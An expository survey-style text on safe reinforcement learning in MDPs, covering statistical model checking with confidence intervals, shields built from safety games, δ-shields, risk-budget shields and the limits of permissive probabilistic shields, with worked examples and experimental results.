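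Statistical model checking means estimating the probability of a property from simulated runs. Ashok and colleagues made it practical for MDPs by counting transitions and building a partial model from the counts. For each successor that has appeared, the program subtracts a Hoeffding margin from the observed frequency to get a safe lower estimate of its probability. These estimates add up to less than 1. The program gets an upper bound on V_max by assuming that all the remaining probability leads to a bad state, and a lower bound by assuming that it all leads to safety.

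Suppose an action leads to a bad state or to safety with probability 0.5 each, and five trials give one bad outcome and four safe ones. If this single estimate may fail with probability 0.1, the margin of error is 0.48. The probability of reaching safety is then at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32. The upper bound on the risk therefore falls from 1 to 0.68 after five trials, whereas the 2014 algorithm would have needed more than a billion steps.

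End components are harder to identify without the graph, because there may be an exit that no run has used yet. If an action has an exit, the probability that n trials all miss it is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. To rule out an exit with an error probability of one in a million, the program must try each action that appears to stay inside the component 1,375 times if p_min is 0.01, and about 138,000 times if p_min is 0.0001.

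The program alternates between simulating 10,000 runs and recomputing the bounds by value iteration on the partial model. To keep the total error probability below κ, it allows an error probability of κ/2 for the first calculation, κ/4 for the second, κ/8 for the third and so on. A user can stop the program at any time and get an interval that contains the true value with confidence 1 − κ, though the interval may be wide.

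Ashok and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and a property, including some two-player games, for 30 minutes each. They gave one version of the program only p_min, and gave the other the number of successors of each action as well. The table gives the width of the final interval for five of the models.

| Model | States | Explored, successor counts known | Width, successor counts known | Width, only p_min known |
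|---|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 272 | 100% | 0.009 | 0.171 |
| zeroconf | 670 | 29% | 0.00007 | 0.059 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 100% | 0 | 0.867 |
| rabin-3 | 27,766 | 7% | 0 | 0.026 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 55% | 0.006 | 1 |

With the successor counts, the interval was narrower than 0.01 in 15 of the 16 cases. With p_min alone, it was narrower than 0.1 in six cases, and in five the program learned nothing, so the interval still ran from 0 to 1.

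The first result is less impressive than it looks, because only seven of the 15 cases test estimation. The largest of these is the firewire model, with 83,153 states. In the other eight cases the width was exactly 0. Counting cannot determine a probability exactly, so in those cases the answer must follow from the graph alone, for example because every policy eventually reaches the target with probability 1.

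### Getting more from the same data

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, so it does not use the fact that a transition either happens or doesn't. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) recommended two intervals designed for this case, including one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is the value of p at which the observed number of successes or fewer would occur with probability κ/2, and the lower end is the value at which the observed number or more would occur with probability κ/2.

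The gain is modest in the worst case, when p is near 0.5. Across the test models, the new intervals reduced the number of samples by an average factor of about 1.3. The gain is much larger for the small probabilities that matter for safety. To estimate the slow rover's fall probability of 0.0004 to within a tenth of its value, a Clopper–Pearson interval needs about a million trials instead of a billion. For the 1,000 test drives on the short route, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound on the crash probability is about 0.124 instead of 0.148, so the cautious agent can earn 7.61 instead of 7.35.

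Meggendorfer and colleagues saved more by not estimating probabilities that cannot affect the answer. An action with one successor needs no estimate, and an action with two successors needs only one estimate. Inside an end component, the value depends on which transitions exist but not on how likely they are, so the program can reserve its error budget for the exits. It can also merge a chain of steps into one.

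To measure the combined effect, they ran the standard method on a fixed set of samples, then found how few of those samples the improved method needed to get an equally narrow interval. They left out properties whose value is 0 or 1. Across nine models, the improved method needed between about half and less than a hundredth of the samples. On a model of a network protocol, it needed 455 samples instead of 61,140. However, the intervals were not always narrow enough to be useful. On one wireless network model, the standard method used 2.5 million samples and the improved method 179,000 to get an interval of width 0.91, which gives almost no information about the risk.

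*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) still follows the same approach, combining Clopper–Pearson intervals with a union bound to build shields. If the graph is unknown, the method uses p_min to decide when the list of successors is complete. Once the lower estimates for the observed successors add up to more than 1 − p_min, less than p_min is left, which is too little for another successor. The union bound must also cover every conceivable transition, up to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 1,000 states and four actions, it covers 4 million transitions instead of, say, 8,000, but by Hoeffding's formula the number of trials per action rises by only half.

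Even on small models, a guaranteed interval can take too long to shrink. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) compared Hoeffding intervals with other estimates on five models of 202 to 2,000 states. The graph was known, and the data came from the agent's own training runs. The Hoeffding intervals sometimes remained too wide to show that any action met the risk threshold. Their default method updates the intervals more quickly but offers no guarantee from finite data, only convergence in the limit.

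### When partial exploration helps

How much work partial exploration takes depends on how widely the relevant runs spread, rather than on the number of states. Brázdil and colleagues' model with 26.6 million states was easy because a near-optimal policy hardly ever left a small part of it. The consensus model has only 272 states, but Ashok and colleagues' program explored all of them. In the worst case, where runs spread evenly over a million states whose risks are all unknown, the program must explore about 990,000 of them before the bounds can come within 0.01 of each other.

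How much the program must explore also depends on the question. To prove that V_min(s₀) is at most ν, it only needs to find one cautious policy and explore the states that policy is likely to reach, ignoring those that only riskier policies would visit. To prove that every policy is safe, it must bound V_max by following each action until the action's upper bound is low enough. Finding a near-optimal safe policy is also demanding, because the program must show that no unexplored action would earn much more.

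When transition probabilities are unknown, every action that matters needs thousands of trials, even with partial exploration. If a model consists of many independent parts, learning the parts separately can take fewer trials. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) do this in *Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* for systems with more than 10²⁰ states, where a few distributions for individual tasks determine every transition probability.

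## Shields computed from safety games, from 2018

When an agent must never reach a bad state, it matters which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are, so a safety game replaces chance with an opponent. The agent picks an action, the opponent picks any next state that the action could lead to, and the agent wins if it never enters a bad state.

### The most permissive strategy

The control engineers Ramadge and Wonham (1987) solved a version of this problem in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*. They studied systems such as factories, where a supervisor can prevent some events but not others. It can stop a machine from starting but not from breaking down. They reduced the design of a supervisor to finding the largest set of permitted event sequences that no uncontrollable event can leave. The union of any two such sets is another such set, so a largest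 one exists. It gives a single best supervisor, which restricts the system as little as possible.

This uniqueness depends on the supervisor observing every event. Suppose that pressing either of two buttons alone is safe but pressing both is not, and that the supervisor cannot tell whether someone has pressed the first. It must disable one button from the start, and neither choice is more permissive than the other. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, note that a unique most permissive solution may not exist under partial observation.

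For games, where authors usually call a policy a strategy, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) credits the corresponding result to Thomas (1995), in *On the synthesis of strategies in infinite games*. If the agent can win a safety game, there is a unique most permissive winning strategy, and the actions it allows depend only on the current state. The algorithm works backwards from the bad states:

1. Mark every bad state.
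2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

Suppose the rover from earlier sections sets out again from its base, across a plain. It can follow a road or take a loose gravel track, where it may slide onto the slope above the ravine.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
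|---|---|---|
| Base | wait | base |
| Base | leave | plain |
| Plain | road | plain, base |
| Plain | track | track |
| Track | forward | base, slope |
| Track | reverse | plain, slope |
| Slope | creep | slope, base, ravine |
| Slope | dash | base, ravine |

The algorithm first marks the ravine. It then marks the slope, because creeping and dashing can both end in the ravine. Next it marks the track, because driving forward and reversing can both end on the slope. The plain stays unmarked because the rover can take the road, and the base stays unmarked too. The only action to block in the unmarked states is turning onto the track, which happens three steps before the rover could fall.

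An agent that uses only allowed actions never enters a marked state, so it never enters a bad one. It also never runs out of actions, since the algorithm marks every state that has no allowed action. But if the agent takes a blocked action, the opponent can move to a marked state and force a crash from there. In the original MDP, the random transitions match this opponent's moves with positive probability. The unmarked states are therefore exactly those where the minimal risk V_min is 0.

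If the algorithm keeps count of the safe actions left in each state, it needs to examine each transition only once, so its running time is proportional to the number of transitions, as Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023) note in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*. They also consider requirements that something must happen again and again, such as returning to a charging station. For these, a list of allowed actions per state is not enough. The agent may delay its return any finite number of times but not forever, so a list that blocks the delay is too strict and one that allows it is too lax.

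### Adding a shield to a learning agent

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, presented at a conference in 2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues used this strategy to protect learning agents. Their shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. Before the choice, it gives the agent a list of safe actions. After the choice, it passes on a safe action unchanged and replaces an unsafe one. The second arrangement also works for an agent that has finished training and does not know about the shield. The agent can also rank several actions, in which case the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

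To build the shield, a designer supplies one automaton that describes the safety rules and another, called an abstraction, that is a simplified model of what the environment can do. Combining them gives the safety game. In one example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. Its solution blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. It also blocks closing the valve at 3 litres, because the tank could be empty before the valve may open again.

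Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent always obeys the safety rules and always has an action available, as long as the abstraction includes everything the environment can do. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts this as a win for the agent, and the shield allows every action from then on. An unexpectedly fast inflow would therefore turn off the protection when the tank might overflow.

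They also prove minimum interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if, in some MDP consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, that action creates a risk that no later choice can remove. The real MDP may be less dangerous, so the shield can block safe actions. If the inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, for example, opening the valve at 94 litres would be safe, but a shield that allows for 2 litres per second would still block it.

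Shielding also preserves the convergence of learning algorithms. The environment and the shield together form another MDP, with the unsafe actions removed, so any algorithm that converges to an optimal policy on ordinary MDPs also converges here, to the best policy the shield allows. For this to hold, the agent must in general observe the shield's state as well as the environment's, for example how long the valve has been open. A shield that replaces actions must also choose the replacements by a fixed rule. Learning methods without a convergence proof, such as many that use neural networks, do not gain one from shielding, but the safety guarantee still holds for them.

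Where Alshiekh and colleagues report a shield's computation time in their experiments, it is at most about two seconds. One shield kept a simulated car from hitting walls in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. It tracked only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, not the car's exact position and heading. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank experiment, agents found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much faster with one.

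A shield can also make learning worse if the agent learns incorrectly from its corrections. On a 15 by 9 grid with a moving opponent, one agent ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrected ones, and it found the best path. Agents that submitted a single action or received penalties learned worse paths.

Another test used Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine rescues divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without divers. The agent never broke either rule, and its score was about the same as without the shield. Neither rule concerned enemy submarines, so the guarantee did not cover attacks.

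### When every action carries some risk

Building a shield without probabilities takes far less data. Estimating the slower rover's fall probability of 0.0004 to within 10% takes about a million trials, but about 11,500 are enough to see at least one fall with 99% probability. Once the designer knows that a fall is possible, its exact probability does not change the shield. The shield can be unsafe if the list of transitions omits a possible one, and too strict if it includes an impossible one.

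The drawback of a safety game is that it treats random events as an opponent's deliberate moves. The ghosts in Pac-Man may move at random, but a safety game models them as a team working together to catch the player. Heck and colleagues point out that a shield may block most actions if it blocks every action with a positive probability of eventual disaster.

Frozen Lake is a test problem in which a robot crosses a slippery grid with holes. In Chakraborty and colleagues' version, the robot usually moves in its chosen direction but may slip to either side, never backwards. When there is a hole next to the robot, the only move certain to avoid it is directly away from it. A cell next to two holes therefore has no safe action, so the algorithm marks it and then treats it as a hole when checking neighbouring cells.

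Suppose a 10 by 10 grid has ten holes along one diagonal and the target in one of the two corners off that diagonal. The marking then spreads to every cell except the target, so no winning strategy exists even from the cell next to the target. But a robot that starts there can keep its risk below one in 100 million by always heading for the target, because it would have to slip away at least eight times to reach a hole.

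Guaranteeing safety with certainty is more realistic when random quantities have known limits, such as the tank's flow rates or the running times of tasks in a scheduler. Without such limits, the δ-shields introduced by Jansen and colleagues compare the risks of actions instead of blocking every risky one.

### Making the model smaller

The safety game can still be far too large to solve. Often the most effective remedy is to leave out whatever does not affect safety. For example, Chakraborty and colleagues reduced Pac-Man from 10¹⁶ states to 10⁷ by dropping the food pills.

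That reduction is exact because two states that differ only in their pills have the same safe moves. In the original arcade game, some pills make the ghosts harmless for a while. A model could still leave out these pills by treating ghosts as always dangerous, but the shield would then block some safe moves.

In Jansen and colleagues' version of classic Pac-Man, leaving out the pills reduces the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹², which is still too many for a model checker. They therefore looked only 10 steps ahead from each state and analysed each ghost separately. For a maze of 27 by 25 squares with four ghosts, this took 269,426 runs of the model checker and about five and a half hours.

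Analysing threats separately can miss dangers they pose together. Pac-Man in a corridor with a ghost at each end could escape either ghost alone, but not both. Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, gives a condition under which separate analysis works. If the rules are pure safety rules, a designer can compute a supervisor for each one and disable every event that any supervisor disables. But these supervisors may halt the system by disabling every controllable event. An agent in an MDP must always act, and two separate shields may leave it with no action that both allow.

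### Looking only at the near future

A program can analyse the states that the agent may soon reach, instead of computing a shield for every state in advance. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) call this online shielding, and in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* they test it on a two-player version of Snake. Each player steers a snake through corridors to collect apples without hitting the other snake or itself. A snake can turn only at crossings. While it travels along a corridor, the program builds a model of what could happen up to h steps after the next crossing. A model checker then computes the lowest possible collision probability for each direction the snake could take there. Unlike a safety game, this requires a probabilistic model of the other snake.

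With h up to 17, all computations took less than a second. With h = 20, they took less than a second on average and about three seconds at worst. The time grows exponentially with h, and near h = 30 the average exceeded 10 seconds. Lengthening the snakes from 10 to 15 made little difference to the time, although it greatly increases the number of possible positions in the whole game.

With h = 15, a simple learning agent had no collisions during training. It then won 96 of 100 test games, compared with 54 for an agent trained without a shield. The shield stayed on during these tests because agents that train with a shield may not learn to avoid danger themselves. Könighofer and colleagues showed this with a neural-network agent that earned rewards for cutting off its opponent. When they removed the shield after training, the agent won 698 of 1,000 games, while one trained without a shield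 won 870. Penalising the agent for every blocked action raised its wins only to between 741 and 776. With a strict shield switched on, all the agents won between 906 and 925 games and never lost through a collision.

Those results do not guarantee safety for a whole game. A shield that looks only two steps ahead would let the rover turn onto the track, because the ravine is three steps away. Once the rover is on the track, every action could lead to the ravine within two steps, so the shield can no longer prevent the risk. In Jansen and colleagues' tests, a 10-step shield could not stop three or four ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. Small risks can also add up. If each of 100 decisions carries an independent 1% risk of a crash, the risk of at least one crash is about 63%.

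Könighofer and colleagues also give no upper limit on the computing time, so the agent may reach a crossing before the shield is ready. They recommend the method only where the agent can safely wait, which a moving car often cannot do.

A short lookahead can guarantee lasting safety if it ends somewhere known to be safe forever. For the rover, the base is such a place, because it can wait there indefinitely. In model predictive shielding, a related method that Könighofer and colleagues describe, the program checks before each action whether a backup policy could still bring the agent to such a place within k steps. If not, the backup policy takes over. This method avoids solving the whole game but requires a reliable backup policy, and it may reject safe actions if that policy cannot recover from them in time.

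## Shields that allow a bounded risk, from 2018

When every route carries some risk, a shield built from a safety game allows the agent few or no actions. A more useful shield would let the agent take risks as long as its probability of reaching a bad state is at most ν. This is difficult because ν applies to all possible runs together, while a shield has to allow or block each action during a single run.

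### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen and colleagues proposed the δ-shield in 2018. A model checker first computes the risk of each action, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The safest action in state s has risk V_min(s). If r(s, a) is the risk of action a, the shield allows a when

δ · r(s, a) ≤ V_min(s)

The factor δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, so if the safest action has a risk of 2%, the shield blocks anything above 4%. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The risks are stored in a lookup table, so δ can change while the agent is running. Jansen and colleagues lower it slightly when the agent stops making progress and restore it once progress resumes.

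Because the test is relative, the agent always has an allowed action. If ghosts have almost surrounded Pac-Man and even the best move has a risk of 40%, a fixed limit of 5% per move would block every move, while the δ-shield still allows the best one. Jansen and colleagues prove that the shield leaves V_min unchanged in every state, since it never blocks the safest action. This guarantees that the agent can still follow a safest policy, but it doesn't limit the risk of the other policies the shield allows.

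The relative test is of little use when the safest action carries no risk, so that V_min(s) is 0. For any δ above 0, the shield then blocks every action with a positive risk, however small, as a shield from a safety game would.

For their experiments, Jansen and colleagues had to estimate how the ghosts move, so they watched ghosts in small mazes and counted how often a ghost took each direction given Pac-Man's rough position. They used these frequencies as probabilities, so the computed risks are only as accurate as the frequencies, and the shield does not account for errors in them. The table compares a simple learning agent with and without the shield over 300 training games.

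| Maze | Ghosts | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

In the largest maze, neither agent ever won, so the shielded agent's higher score must have come from eating more pills before a ghost caught it.

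The second test problem was a warehouse in which a fork-lift truck collects packages while other trucks move through the same narrow corridors. Most of the danger is near the exit, where all the trucks deliver their packages, so Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings closest to it. The truck completed 16% of its runs without a shield, 31% with two shielded crossings and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made little further difference. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), by the same group, reports that shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn.

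### How small risks add up

Suppose a rover must cross three gullies. At each of the first two, it can use a safe bridge or drive straight across, which ends in a crash with probability 0.1. The third has no bridge, so the rover must accept a risk of 0.1 there. These probabilities come from an example by Heck and colleagues. Let ν be 0.2.

The minimal risk is 0.1, which the rover achieves by using both bridges. If it drives across the first gully and uses the bridge at the second, its risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is still below the threshold ν. At the second gully, the remaining risk is again 0.19 for driving across and 0.1 for using the bridge. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the rover to drive across both times, because half of 0.19 is 0.095, which is less than 0.1. A rover that does so has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271, well above ν.

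Each test at a gully assumes that the rover will act as safely as possible from then on, but the next test allows it not to. With ten optional gullies instead of two, the shield would allow a total risk of 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 0.69.

The minimal risk can also rise gradually. For example, a road might have ten exits, where leaving at the first carries a crash risk of 0.001, each later exit is twice as risky as the one before, and a crash is certain after the last. Driving past an exit at most doubles the minimal risk, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it every time. An agent can therefore start with a minimal risk of 0.001 and drive to a certain crash without the shield blocking it.

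Jansen and colleagues warned that a sequence of bad choices could violate the safety requirement with high probability. They considered a stricter rule that blocks an action if its risk, assuming the worst possible behaviour afterwards, exceeds a fixed limit. For the rover with a limit of 0.2, this rule blocks driving across the first gully, because the rover might drive across the second as well. It then allows driving across the second, for a total risk of 0.19. But if there were one more optional gully at the start, even its bridge would lead to a state with a worst-case risk of 0.271. The rule would block both actions and leave the rover stuck, although a policy with a risk of 0.1 exists.

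No choice of δ solves the problem in general, because the formula does not contain ν. Heck and colleagues prove that for any δ and ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the δ-shield allows an action that no safe policy could take. Suppose V_min(s₀) and ν are both 0.1 and an action has a risk of 0.15. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the action, although any policy that takes it with certainty is unsafe. In another MDP, every policy is safe but the shield still blocks some of them. Heck and colleagues cite a review co-written by most of the δ-shield's inventors, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), for the point that standard probabilistic shields don't keep risk below a chosen threshold.

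### Giving the agent a risk budget

The rover would stay below the threshold if it kept track of how much risk it had already taken. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to build a shield with a safety proof. They assume that all transition probabilities relevant to safety are known, but the rewards need not be.

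The first step is to compute an upper bound U(s) on the minimal risk V_min(s) of every state, within ε of the true value. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration for this, because ordinary value iteration gives only a lower bound. They require, in addition, that every state that is not bad has an action a with

Σ P(s, a, s′) · U(s′) ≤ U(s)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. This condition ensures that the agent always has a permitted choice.

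The second step adds a risk budget to the state. In place of s, the agent is in a pair (s, q), where q is the probability of failure still permitted. It starts in (s₀, ν). At each step it chooses a probability π(a) for every available action and declares a budget q(s′) for every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if each q(s′) lies between U(s′) and 1 and the average of the new budgets is no more than the current one:

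Σ π(a) · Σ P(s, a, s′) · q(s′) ≤ q

The first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. A bad state always has a budget of 1, because U is 1 there.

In the example with three gullies, the rover starts with a budget of 0.2. If it drives across the first gully, it crashes with probability 0.1 and otherwise continues with a budget of q₁, so 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q₁ can be at most 0.2, which limits q₁ to 0.111. Driving across the second gully would then need a budget of 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the rover uses the first bridge instead, it keeps the full budget of 0.2 and may drive across the second gully. The rover can also randomize. With a budget of 0.111 at the second gully, the shield lets it drive across with probability 0.123 and use the bridge otherwise, which brings its total risk to exactly 0.2.

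The proof of safety uses induction on the number of steps. From a state (s, q) that is not bad, the probability of a crash within zero steps is 0, which is at most q. Suppose that from every state the probability of a crash within n steps is at most that state's budget. Then the probability of a crash within n + 1 steps is at most the average budget of the next states, which the shield keeps at or below q. The bound therefore holds for every n, so the probability of ever crashing is also at most q, which is ν for the starting state. The proof does not depend on how good the policy is, so it also covers an agent that has just begun to learn.

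By a second theorem, if U equals V_min, the best policy in the extended MDP earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original one. This is because any safe policy can declare, for each next state, its true risk from there. These declarations always satisfy the inequality, so the shield never blocks the policy. If U is an approximation, the reward approaches the optimum as U approaches V_min, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below ν. Without this slack, even a slight overestimate at s₀ would exceed ν and rule out every policy. The theorem does not specify how small ε must be to bring the reward within a given margin of the optimum.

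In the extended MDP, the best policy needs neither memory nor further randomization, because the budget records what matters about the past and each choice already includes probabilities. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore search for it. However, the space of choices is much larger, since the agent must also choose a budget for every possible next state. Once these budgets are fixed, only a single inequality restricts the action probabilities, so the agent never needs to mix more than two actions at once. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this to encode the choices in a form that a neural network can output.

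They tested the shield with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on six problems with thresholds between 0.001 and 0.05. Five of the problems had between 81 and 900 states. In one, a media player had to keep a 20-packet buffer from running empty, and the probability of using its fast download mode in more than half of 40 steps could be at most 0.001. The largest was Pac-Man with one ghost on a 15-by-19 grid. Its safety model left out the coins but still had more than 100,000 states.

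The shielded agents stayed within the threshold throughout training and testing. On the four grid problems with a single reward of 1 for reaching a target, they eventually earned 1 or almost 1. They learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO on most problems. They learned much more slowly on two maps where the direct path ran through lava, because they had to find a way around it while unshielded PPO could go straight through.

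Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also compared the shield with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two common methods for constrained MDPs. Both appeared to learn the constraint but earned significantly less than the shielded agent. Such low thresholds might have put the two methods at a disadvantage, so the researchers raised the threshold to 0.5 and gave them up to a million steps. CPO then found the optimal policy on the smallest grid and in the media problem, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not find it in either. On the three other small grids, neither method converged.

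### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

The 2025 shield requires an agent that declares budgets. Many agents only output actions, but a shield computed from a safety game can protect them. In 2026, Heck and colleagues asked what such a shield can guarantee when ν is above 0.

Heck and colleagues define a shield broadly. It takes the history so far, including the action probabilities chosen at each earlier step, and the probabilities that the agent proposes for its next action. It returns the probabilities that the agent will actually use. A shield is safe if it turns every policy into one with a risk of at most ν, and it is permissive if it never changes a policy that is already safe. For ν = 0, the shield from a safety game has both properties. They prove that for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with only five states for which no shield has both.

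In a five-state example with ν = 0.5, a fair coin sends the agent from the start state to a left or right state. In either one, the agent can stop, which leads to a safe end state, or jump, which always leads to the bad state.

| Policy | On the left | On the right | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | jump | stop | 0.5 |
| B | stop | jump | 0.5 |
| C | jump | jump | 1 |

Policies A and B are safe, so a permissive shield must not interfere with them. It must therefore allow A's jump on the left and B's jump on the right. Policy C proposes the same jump as A on the left, after the same history, and the same jump as B on the right. The shield cannot distinguish C from the safe policies, so it allows both jumps, and the risk is 1. Blocking either jump would stop C but would also interfere with A or B.

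The same argument works for other thresholds if the first step can also end the run immediately. For ν = 0.1, the first step leads to each side with probability 0.05, to the bad state with probability 0.05, and to the safe end otherwise. Jumping on only one side gives a total risk of 0.1, and jumping on both gives 0.15. More computing power or memory would not help, because the shield has no information about what the agent would have done if the coin had landed differently.

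### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield can fill this gap by making an assumption about the paths the agent did not take. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest behaviour on those paths, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes the most dangerous.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk that the agent has taken. If h is the probability of reaching the current state s along the path so far, a choice adds

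h · (risk of the choice − V_min(s))

to the total. The shield allows the choice if the new total is at most ν − V_min(s₀), and otherwise restricts the agent to the safest actions. For the rover with ν = 0.2, the limit is 0.1. Driving across the first gully adds 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09, which the shield allows. Driving across the second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, for a total of 0.171, so the shield blocks it. In this example the assumption does no harm, because the only path not taken is the one that ends in an immediate crash.

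In the two-sided example, however, a jump on the left adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, exactly the limit, and a jump on the right adds the same amount in a separate run. Each run on its own stays within the limit, so the shield allows policy C. Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, and that the agent's actions on its current path are always consistent with some safe policy. This weaker form of safety does not limit the overall risk to ν.

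The pessimistic shield adds up how much the agent's choices have reduced risk compared with the most dangerous policy. For each choice, it takes V_max(s), subtracts the risk of that choice assuming the agent follows the most dangerous policy afterwards, and again weights the difference by h. It lets the agent choose freely only when the total reaches V_max(s₀) − ν. The rover's highest possible risk is 0.271, so it must first reduce this by 0.071. If it tosses a fair coin at the first gully and uses the bridge on heads, it reduces the risk by only 0.0405, so the pessimistic shield blocks the coin toss. The optimistic shield allows the toss because the extra risk is only 0.045.

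In the two-sided example, the pessimistic shield blocks both jumps, so it interferes with A and B as well as C. The shield always keeps the risk at or below ν, and it blocks a choice only if the agent's behaviour so far would also fit an unsafe policy. Heck and colleagues say the optimistic rule treats a policy as innocent until proven guilty, and the pessimistic rule does the reverse.

### Saturated shields and how to build one

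Some shields fall between these two extremes. In the two-sided example, a shield that allows a jump on the left and blocks it on the right is safe, and it allows policy A. It cannot allow anything more without becoming unsafe, so Heck and colleagues call it saturated. The mirror image, which allows B, is also saturated. The same is true of a shield that lets the agent jump with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, for any p between 0 and 1. The riskiest policy it allows has a risk of 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

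None of these shields is best for every agent, whereas safety games have a single most permissive solution. Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield, but for MDPs with cycles their proof relies on the axiom of choice and doesn't provide a way to compute one.

They can, however, build shields that come closer and closer. The offline method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and a log of situations in which the agent proposed a riskier choice. It goes through the log in order and adds a choice to the shield only if the riskiest policy that the enlarged shield would allow still has a risk of at most ν. Every shield along the way is safe. The result depends on the order of the log, because accepting a useless risk early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a valuable one later.

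The online method needs no log. It shields the agent during each episode, then adds whichever of the agent's proposals it safely can to the allowed choices before the next. In the two-sided example, suppose the agent always proposes to jump and the coin first sends it left. The shield blocks that jump. After the episode, the method adds the jump on the left to the allowed choices, so the agent may jump there in future, but the method can then never add the jump on the right.

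Heck and colleagues show that updating the shield immediately would be unsafe, even though the agent would no longer have to wait an episode for a choice that is safe to add. In its first episode, the agent would get permission to jump on whichever side it lands on, so the risk of that episode before the coin toss would be 1. Updating between episodes avoids this because the shield is already fixed when the coin is tossed.

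### How the shields compare in practice

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four models with known probabilities: a corridor with slippery cells (15 states), a power-management problem (797 states), and a small and a large drone-delivery problem (1,859 and about 87,000 states). On each model they used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that chose at random. They tested each agent at three thresholds on each model, for a total of 36 combinations.

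The minimal risk was 0 at the start of every model, so the original δ-shield behaved like a shield from a safety game and allowed no risk. The experiments therefore also included an additive δ-shield, which limits the difference between an action's risk and the minimal risk instead of their ratio. The table gives the risk and the share of the agent's proposed actions that each shield allowed.

| Model and agent | ν | Additive δ-shield | Offline shield | Online shield | Safest actions only |
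|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% | 0.100, 20% | 0, 2% |
| Power management, greedy | 0.01 | 0.479, 100% | 0.010, 79% | 0.010, 79% | 0, 77% |
| Power management, greedy | 0.2 | 0.479, 100% | 0.097, 91% | 0.062, 87% | 0, 77% |
| Small drone, timid | 0.01 | 0.002, 73% | 0.010, 83% | 0.009, 81% | 0, 55% |
| Small drone, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 66% | 0.160, 54% | 0, 21% |
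| Small drone, random | 0.2 | 0.052, 84% | 0, 72% | 0, 72% | 0, 72% |
| Large drone, greedy | 0.2 | 0.139, 92% | 0.200, 74% | 0.197, 73% | 0, 16% |

In the power-management model, the additive δ-shield blocked none of the greedy agent's actions. The risk stayed at 0.479, the same as without a shield and almost 48 times the threshold of 0.01. With this shield, the risk exceeded the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations. The shield sometimes did well. For the greedy agent on the large drone model, it allowed more than the new shields and kept the risk below the threshold. But a user would have to check the result for each agent, which a shield is supposed to make unnecessary.

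The offline and online shields always come with a proof of safety, and in several cases they allowed many actions besides the safest ones, but the gain varies widely. For the greedy agent in power management at ν = 0.01, the share of allowed actions rose only from 77% to 79%, and for the random agent on the small drone model it did not rise. This share is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, since one blocked action can matter more to the reward than many allowed ones.

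The pessimistic shield allowed about as much as the safest-actions shield, and the optimistic one blocked very little. The random agent on the large drone model still had a risk of about 0.78 with the optimistic shield at every threshold.

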